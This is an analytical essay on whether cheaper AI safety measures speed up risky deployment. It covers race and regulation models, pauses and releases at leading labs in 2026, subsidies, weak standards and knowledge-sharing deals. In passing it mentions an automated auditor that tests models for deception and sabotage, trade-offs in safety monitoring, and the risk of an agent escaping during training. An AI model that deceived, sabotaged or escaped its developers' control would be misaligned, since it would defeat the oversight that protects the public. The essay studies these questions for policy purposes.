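Even when a company holds back, cheaper safety measures don't necessarily make its releases more dangerous. Suppose a company won't release a model until its chance of causing serious harm is below 1 percent, and the necessary safeguards take six weeks to build. If better methods cut this to two weeks, the model comes out four weeks sooner and is just as safe. The next model may also come sooner, so harm per year could rise even though no single release is more dangerous. Trammell's laboratory behaves differently because it has no fixed standard.

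### Signs that restraint is still weak

A company's standard can also change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to go ahead with development only if it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Security Careers Help, a website that cites TIME's review of the new policy, reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it considered itself the leader in AI and believed that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. So if Anthropic is level with its rivals, it can keep these promises by being as careful as they are, even if they are not very careful.

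Anthropic went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out voluntary steps the company was taking, including a six-week delay to its next model. He said that the delay was not a response to any incident, and that it would last longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead, for instance, would lose about half of it.

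But the delay applies only to the first stage of training for one model. Smaller-scale research continues (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026) and will make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic also released two other models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. It has since put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

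Progress may also remain fast by past standards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks out of 26 would still make as much progress as it used to make in 40 weeks.

Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's October filing for investors gives some independent reason to believe the delay is real, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. OpenAI's repairs are also hard to check. In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep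 AI systems under control, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic didn't stop the release of new frontier models elsewhere. Google wasn't necessarily careless, since it may have had adequate safeguards or held back other systems.

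### Whose restraint counts?

In Polborn's model, a catastrophe strikes everyone if the least restricted system passes an unknown limit. Developers differ in how much they value winning relative to what they would lose in a catastrophe. Only the preferences of the most reckless developer, the one that values winning most on this measure, determine which levels of restriction can be equilibria.

If every developer has settled on the same level of restrictions, none gains by becoming more cautious alone. A developer that loosens its restrictions improves its chance of winning but raises the risk for everyone, including itself. The developer that values winning most is the first to find this worthwhile. If it loosens its restrictions, the others will too, since they face the added risk either way.

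Polborn works out an example in which the danger rises in proportion to how far developers loosen their restrictions. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)],

where N is the number of developers, α measures how much a stronger system improves the odds of winning, and π is the value of winning to the most reckless developer, as a share of its loss from catastrophe.

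Suppose there are three developers and α is 3. If each values winning at a tenth of its loss from catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent. If one instead values winning at half its loss, the chance rises to 22 percent, and it stays there even if the other two become ten times as cautious.

Safer technology doesn't change the 22 percent either, at first. If research halves the danger at every level, all three developers loosen their restrictions twice as far, which cancels the gain. Further safety gains reduce the chance of catastrophe only once the developers are using the most powerful systems they can build.

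In this model, we can't tell from the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic whether cheaper safety would backfire. We would need to know whether the least cautious serious competitor is holding back. If that competitor already builds the most powerful system it can, and the danger depends only on the least restricted system, safety work that reaches that competitor is good in the simple way Trammell's commenter described.

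In Polborn's basic model, every developer chooses the same level of restriction, which doesn't quite fit 2026. He considers a variation in which more powerful systems also cost more to build. Developers that value winning much less than the others may then build weaker systems, but the strongest system still determines the risk.

How much one developer's restraint reduces the risk depends on the danger. Someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers can look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards, so one careless company could undo much of the others' caution. But when the danger is an agent escaping during training, each company that runs such training adds its own chance of an escape, and a pause at any of them removes some of the risk. A safeguard that ends one company's pause could then add to the total risk even if its rivals never paused.

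The commenter similarly worried that if developers disagree about how dangerous AI is, the one that expects the least danger may press ahead. The commenter thought that much technical safety work helps by giving developers a shared understanding of the risk. In Polborn's terms, evidence that persuades the most reckless developer could lower the risk for everyone, while further caution from the others would not.

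Better evidence can also remove restraint. Polborn gives an example from the first atomic bomb project, when some physicists feared that an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. According to a history he quotes, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the project if the chance was more than about three in a million. Calculations put it slightly lower, and work continued. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model.

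### Could competition reward safety?

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that competition has pushed companies to make their models better behaved, rather than eroding their restraint. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that uses realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour from a model. A separate model scores the results. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply during 2025, even as capabilities rose. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with significant progress, but not xAI.

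If customers prefer well-behaved models, a safety improvement can help a company win without any sacrifice. The safety tax is then negative, and companies will adopt the improvement whatever their rivals do. The gain could still be offset if a company used the more reliable model for riskier work, such as running many agents at once with little supervision. Total harm could then rise even as the score for each conversation improved, and Petri's scores can't show whether this has happened.

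Rinehart himself says there is no guarantee that better detection will keep pace with capability. Anthropic's account of the months around his April article suggests that the company was struggling to keep up. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the July incidents, though it also thinks its checks may have prevented worse ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also hopes that companies will compete on safety, but by September he had concluded that they must slow down as well to give safety work time to catch up.

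Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives another reason to expect it to help when safety measures reduce usefulness less. It describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, and a monitoring system that prevents half of all accidents reduces usefulness by that much. If an improved version reduces usefulness by only 5 percent, the developer can add a second measure that reduces it by another 5. If the second measure prevents half of the remaining accidents, the two together prevent 75 percent, with the same total loss of usefulness as before.

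The result depends on the limit staying fixed. A developer that thinks preventing half of the accidents is enough will keep the first measure and skip the second, which makes the product more useful but no safer. Redwood Research's account also counts refusing to train or release a dangerous model as a safety measure, one that requires a large sacrifice. If a safeguard makes such a model acceptable with a much smaller sacrifice, the developer could add other protections, but it could also use the difference to move faster, as in risk compensation.

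Redwood Research expects the budget model to work well when competition is rushing a reasonable developer, or when safety-minded staff can bargain with their employer over which measures to adopt. It expects the model to work badly when a company is trying to satisfy outsiders with different beliefs, such as politicians or the public. The company will then choose whatever reassures those people at the lowest cost, which may not reduce risk the most.

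Much of the restraint in 2026 came after public incidents, when politicians and technology experts pressed companies to slow down. A cheap measure that looked impressive but did little could have relieved that pressure and ended a pause early. Another commenter on Trammell's essay warned that a safety project may do more harm than good if people think it has reduced risk by much more than it really has, so it is worth telling them the truth.

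### Why the pauses don't show cause and effect

OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work after adding safeguards, as the theory would predict. But the theory is about what happens when safety becomes cheaper, and it's not clear that it did. The companies mostly did more safety work. Anthropic, for example, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy for a time and paused most new product features. To test the theory, we would need to know what the same company would have done if safety had cost more or less, and nobody observed that.

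We could also misread the timing. A company decides when its safeguards are good enough, and if it is under pressure to resume, it may declare them finished sooner. The safeguards and the restart would still coincide, but the wish to restart would have determined how much safety work the company did, rather than the reverse. OpenAI might also have ended its September pause after 11 days even if its agents had found nothing to fix.

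At the same time, incidents made the danger look greater and more capable models made deployment more valuable. In the basic game, developers deploy when the private cost k falls below aV, and k, a and V were probably all changing during 2026. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19 and announced its delay 11 days later. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining major stock indexes. So the rise doesn't show whether investors welcomed the delay, and we can't tell what the delay cost Anthropic.

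OpenAI's agreement with SpaceX has more than one possible explanation. In August, OpenAI planned to stop supplying models to a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. In December, it agreed to continue and to offer its more capable Astra models there too. bdnews24's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models, and that OpenAI had improved its own safeguards. Better safety may have led to the wider deployment, but a good enough offer could have too, and the companies didn't disclose the price.

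A safeguard that became cheaper for one capability but not for another would provide more convincing evidence. Suppose a new method made it easy to detect misuse of hacking skills but didn't help detect dangerous uses of biology. If companies then widened access to hacking tools but kept the same limits on biology, general pressure to release models faster would be a less likely explanation. Researchers would still need to check that demand for hacking tools hadn't risen at the same time, using records of what the companies had planned to release before the method appeared as a separate check.

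## Should safety be made cheaper anyway, and under what rules?

Funders, researchers and governments have to choose which safety measures to support before anyone knows how strongly developers will respond. One danger is that cheaper safety will cross a cost threshold and lead a developer to deploy something it would otherwise have held back. There are also two arguments that safety work can do harm even if this never happens.

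### Careful developers could fall behind

An argument about technical safety research rests on four premises:

1. More capable AI developers improve faster, for instance because they attract more investment and use better models in their own research.
2. Careful developers progress more slowly than reckless ones, because tests use computing power and a failed test can mean retraining.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
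4. Unless governments enforce standards, careful developers adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend.

Each new safeguard therefore slows the careful developers, the reckless ones gain a lead, and the lead grows.

Suppose a careful and a reckless developer are equally likely to win a race. The risk of disaster is 10 percent if the careful one wins and 40 percent if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 25 percent. A new safeguard halves the careful developer's risk but slows it down, cutting its chance of winning to 30 percent. The overall risk rises to 29.5 percent. If the safeguard didn't slow the developer, the overall risk would fall to 22.5 percent.

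The harm here comes from a change in who wins, not from anyone switching from holding to deploying. That change happens because safety measures slow developers down, so cheaper measures are a remedy. A safeguard that slows them less weakens the second premise, and reckless developers are more likely to adopt it, which weakens the fourth.

The first premise is also doubtful, since laggards can copy leaders. Even if all four premises are true, they support enforcing standards more than stopping research. If a rule made both developers use the safeguard, and the safeguard halved the risk from each without changing their chances of winning, the overall risk would be 12.5 percent. Research would still be needed, because somebody has to invent the safeguard before a government can require it.

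### Failing later, from higher up

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. They argue that AI safety may work in the same way:

1. A safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
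2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that we shouldn't provide safety measures. They offer it as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

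The argument could apply to a single developer that never changes its plans, because safety only delays the failure while the system grows more powerful. It doesn't depend on a rival or a cost threshold.

Suppose AI's power grows by one unit a year and a failure does damage equal to the AI's power at the time. If safety work halves the yearly chance of failure from 20 to 10 percent, the expected date of the first failure moves from year 5 to year 10, and the expected damage from it doubles. But if the danger ends after 10 years because researchers learn to control even the most powerful systems, the same work lowers the expected damage from 3.4 to 3.0. If the danger lasts 20 years, the work raises the expected damage from 4.7 to 6.4. So the argument can work even if failure isn't certain, but the danger has to last a long time.

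Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Safety depends on fallible people and institutions, and near-perfect safety requires precision that destruction doesn't. Even if AI improved safety as fast as it added danger, chance fluctuations would sometimes put the danger ahead. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually, but we can't infer from them how long the dangerous period will last.

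The calculation also counts only the first failure. If people survive each failure and keep developing AI, halving the yearly risk halves the expected total damage, from 42 to 21 over 20 years. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but it is still clearly right. They reply that one AI disaster may affect the next. A small one might prompt precautions that prevent a large one, while a good safety record might attract funding and bring the worst disaster sooner. Their argument is most persuasive if a small early disaster would make people stop.

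They also make an exception for measures that both prevent failures and limit the damage from them. Handles fixed to the cliff would make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she slipped. She might climb higher and still be safer. For AI, a reliable way to isolate a failing system might have both effects. Limiting a system's power would also help, because delaying a failure can't make it worse if the system isn't becoming more powerful.

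### Which safety work to choose

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell advises preferring safety work that protects systems that developers will deploy anyway. To test this, suppose both developers in the basic game already deploy a middling system that costs each of them 10. Either could instead deploy a powerful system, which costs 45 and beats the middling one 80 percent of the time. Upgrading adds 30 to a developer's expected prize, by gaining a lead or cancelling the rival's, but costs 35 more, so neither upgrades.

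| Safety measure | Cost of middling system | Cost of powerful system | What both deploy | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 45 | Middling | 80 |
| Protects only the middling system | 2 | 45 | Middling | 96 |
| Protects only the powerful system | 10 | 37 | Powerful | 26 |
| Protects both equally | 2 | 37 | Middling | 96 |
| Protects the powerful system twice as much | 2 | 29 | Powerful | 42 |

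The advice is sound, but it allows work that also helps the powerful system. The developers upgrade only if the difference between the two costs falls below 30, so a measure that lowers both costs equally does no harm. If only the powerful system's cost fell, and it fell below 10, the developers would upgrade and be better off than at the start.

Trammell also recommends work that developers can respond to only after a long lag. In the last row, suppose the payoffs are yearly and the powerful system takes time to build. The joint payoff is 96 until the developers upgrade and 42 afterwards, compared with 80 without the measure. Each year of delay gains 16 and each later year loses 38, so the measure is a net gain only if the delay lasts more than twice as long as the harm that follows. In the original basic game, where both developers hold at first, a lag brings no such gain because nobody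 is using the system that the measure protects. It only postpones the loss, though this may give a government time to act.

The value of safety work may depend on whose systems it protects. Trammell suggests that if life without AI is better in the United States than in China, work that mainly helps the most powerful systems might backfire more in the United States, because developers there start out more cautious. He is less sure of the comparison between the countries than of the principle, and says the advice reverses if life without AI is better for decision-makers in China.

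Some work is useful even though it doesn't make any system safer. For example, if developers believe their loss from deploying is 25 when it is really 35, an evaluation that reveals the difference makes them hold off. But if they had overestimated the danger, the same evaluation could lead them to deploy.

### Adding a penalty or a cap

Trammell also suggests pushing for a policy that caps capabilities. In the basic game, when safety work cuts the cost of deploying from 35 to 25, a developer gains 5 by deploying instead of holding. A fine of more than 5 therefore makes holding the better choice again. If regulators catch only half of deployments, the fine must exceed 10. When the fine works, nobody pays it and each developer gets 50 instead of 25.

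The expected fine must exceed aV − k, so it has to rise as safety gets cheaper. If safety costs 5, for example, the expected fine must exceed 25. A ban that binds both developers avoids this problem. If the ban binds only A and safety costs 25, B deploys and gets 55 while A gets 20.

A permanent ban would also block deployment that had become worthwhile. In the earlier case, deployment is worth 20 to each developer apart from winning and doesn't affect outsiders, so universal deployment is harmful at costs between 20 and 50. A charge of 30 per deployment would stop developers from deploying in that range. At a cost of 25, for example, social welfare would be 100 instead of 90. At a cost of 15, both would still deploy and welfare would rise to 110, counting the charge as public revenue.

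The right charge is aV − x, where x is again the effect of each deployment on outsiders. The aV term removes the private value of a lead that the rival will cancel, and the −x term makes the developer pay for harm to outsiders. With this charge, cheaper safety can no longer start a harmful race in the basic game. The charge would be hard to set because a regulator can't easily measure the prize, the advantage or the harm. A cap that regulators review as safety improves requires less precision, although they still have to judge when to relax it.

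A regulator can also set different penalties for protected and unprotected systems. In the earlier three-choice game, suppose protection costs 12 and reduces a developer's own expected losses from 20 to 10. Deploying then costs 22 with protection and 20 without it, so both developers skip protection. A fine of more than 2 for skipping it leads both to use it, which reduces outsiders' losses from 120 to 20. But if deploying without protection would cost a developer 40 instead of 20, both already use protection, and the fine has no effect on the race. To make them hold, the regulator would have to charge more than 8 for protected deployment too.

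### Helping the more careful developer

A government could try to help a careful developer win instead. Jensen and colleagues study subsidies for computing power, which each recipient divides between performance and safety. They find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster as low as one likes, because the others can no longer compete and the recipient can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the winner's prize doesn't grow with performance. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger, because the race is still close enough for developers to gain by putting less into safety.

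When performance greatly reduces safety, it is usually better to subsidise the developer that turns computing power into performance more efficiently. The subsidy widens that developer's lead and reduces the pressure on it, whereas subsidising the laggard narrows the gap. But when the conflict between performance and safety is very strong, subsidising neither is safest.

Caution is a less reliable guide to which developer to subsidise. Jensen and colleagues first define a cautious developer as one that thinks safety is expensive to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the rival thinks safety is almost effortless, subsidising the cautious developer is the better choice. But when their beliefs differ only slightly, subsidising the cautious developer often lowers safety, and subsidising the rival may do more good.

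Jensen and colleagues' clearest explanation of the problem uses another definition of the cautious developer, as the one that expects a disaster to be worse. If the cautious developer receives the subsidy, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to offset that loss. If the rival receives it instead, the rival has less reason to cut corners, and the cautious developer sacrifices little safety in response. In one example, where the cautious developer considers a disaster twice as bad as its rival does, subsidising the rival is safer however strongly performance and safety conflict. But when they make safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidising the cautious developer becomes safer if the conflict is strong.

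These results come from numerical solutions at selected values, not proofs. The model also assumes that every developer races, so it can't show whether a subsidy would lead a developer to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that changing prices alone is not especially promising and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. An audit stops the recipient from spending the whole discount on performance. But in the basic game, even a conditional discount lowers the cost of deploying, so it could still start a race between developers who were holding off on deployment. A charge or cap on deployment would guard against that.

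According to Jensen and colleagues, Han and colleagues found that taxing unsafe development and subsidising safe development can each reduce risk, but that only taxes can reduce innovation too much.

### Safety standards that are too weak

Governments could also set a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose AI company and a specialist that adapts the company's technology for a field such as medicine. The regulator first announces the minimum. The general-purpose company then invests in performance and safety, and the specialist adds to both before selling the product. The two companies share the revenue.

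In one of their examples, revenue rises by 1 for each unit of safety or performance. Each company gets half of the revenue and pays the square of the amount it adds to safety plus the square of the amount it adds to performance. The table shows what their formulas imply for safety.

| Minimum safety level | Added by general-purpose company | Added by specialist | Safety of product |
|---|---|---|---|
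| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 for the specialist | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 for the general-purpose company, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A minimum of 0.4 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe than no minimum. The general-purpose company knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 in any case, so it stops working on safety. It then earns 0.2 from the product's safety and spends nothing on it, whereas with no minimum it earns 0.1875 after costs. The same is true of any such minimum between 0.375 and 0.5.

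Laufer and colleagues prove that such a minimum exists whenever costs have this quadratic form, safety and performance don't make each other too much more expensive, and both companies would invest in both without regulation. Letting the companies renegotiate how they share revenue doesn't remove the problem. Rules that cover both companies can backfire if they are too weak, but rules that target only the general-purpose company don't.

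The remedy is to set high enough standards for both companies. In the last row of the table, the product's safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.375 to about 0.44. The companies can't reach this result just by promising to, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised. The general-purpose company expects this and does less too.

The general-purpose company's response is crowding out, not a race to deploy. But cheaper safety can make an old standard too weak. Suppose the specialist's safety work becomes half as expensive. Without a rule, the specialist would add 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the product's safety would rise to 0.75. Under the minimum of 0.7, the general-purpose company still does best by adding nothing, so safety stays at 0.7. The standard used to make the product safer, but now the product is less safe than it would be without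 a rule. Regulators would need to raise the standard as safety gets cheaper.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

If rivals are in different countries, no single regulator can fine both. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leading state could share knowledge to persuade a laggard to stay out of a race. In their model, research brings immediate benefits but can cause accidents that harm both states. The first state to reach a much more powerful form of AI gains a lasting advantage.

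Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one that it has already tested, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, they race. The laggard gets tested technology without having to develop it, the leader is sure to reach powerful AI first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

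The threat to stop sharing works like a fine on deployment. In the basic game at a cost of 25, a developer gains 5 by deploying, so it holds back if deploying would lose it more than 5 in future help. Unconditional sharing could instead encourage deployment by making a risky capability cheap enough for the recipient to use.

Whether the bargain is possible depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. When it is two behind, both states keep the agreement. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears the laggard. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the leader won't share whatever the gap. Higher stakes can therefore make such restraint easier to agree on, whereas in the basic game a bigger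 prize only makes deploying more tempting.

Cash payments sometimes fail where sharing knowledge works. If the leader pays the laggard to stop research but keeps its discoveries to itself, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that expects this will race from the start.

A knowledge-sharing agreement doesn't always require perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager find that some agreements hold even though the laggard could do research in secret, for example when powerful AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful. In other cases, the agreement fails because the laggard could cheat.

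They compare the bargain to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which offers civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries have been able to build such weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty isn't the only reason, because security guarantees also discouraged states from building them. Some studies find that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of these finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

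### When should rivals know where they stand?

Monitoring an agreement can reveal how advanced each rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that this knowledge can raise or lower the danger. The paper extends Armstrong and colleagues' race model by adding luck, so the better-performing state doesn't always win.

If capabilities become public, two states that are far apart have less reason to cut corners, because doing so is unlikely to change who wins, but two that are close have more. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In one example, public information is safer when decisiveness is below 6, and secrecy is safer above that. A state whose performance is 0.1 better than its rival's wins about 65 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 6 and about 88 percent at 20.

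Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are usually less decisive early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed. Disclosure would then be most useful at the start and more dangerous near the end. States would be at least as safe if they didn't even know their own capability, because they couldn't tell whether cutting corners would help them.

History offers examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and US Air Force estimates put it far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the United States sped up its own satellite programme after the Sputnik launch showed that a close rival had moved ahead. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since the researchers chose them to match its predictions.

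In the model, states also choose their safety levels only once and can't punish a rival later. When rivals can respond to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. An inspector who checks that developers obey a limit, but doesn't publish their capabilities, could make cheating easier to detect without showing close rivals how close they are.
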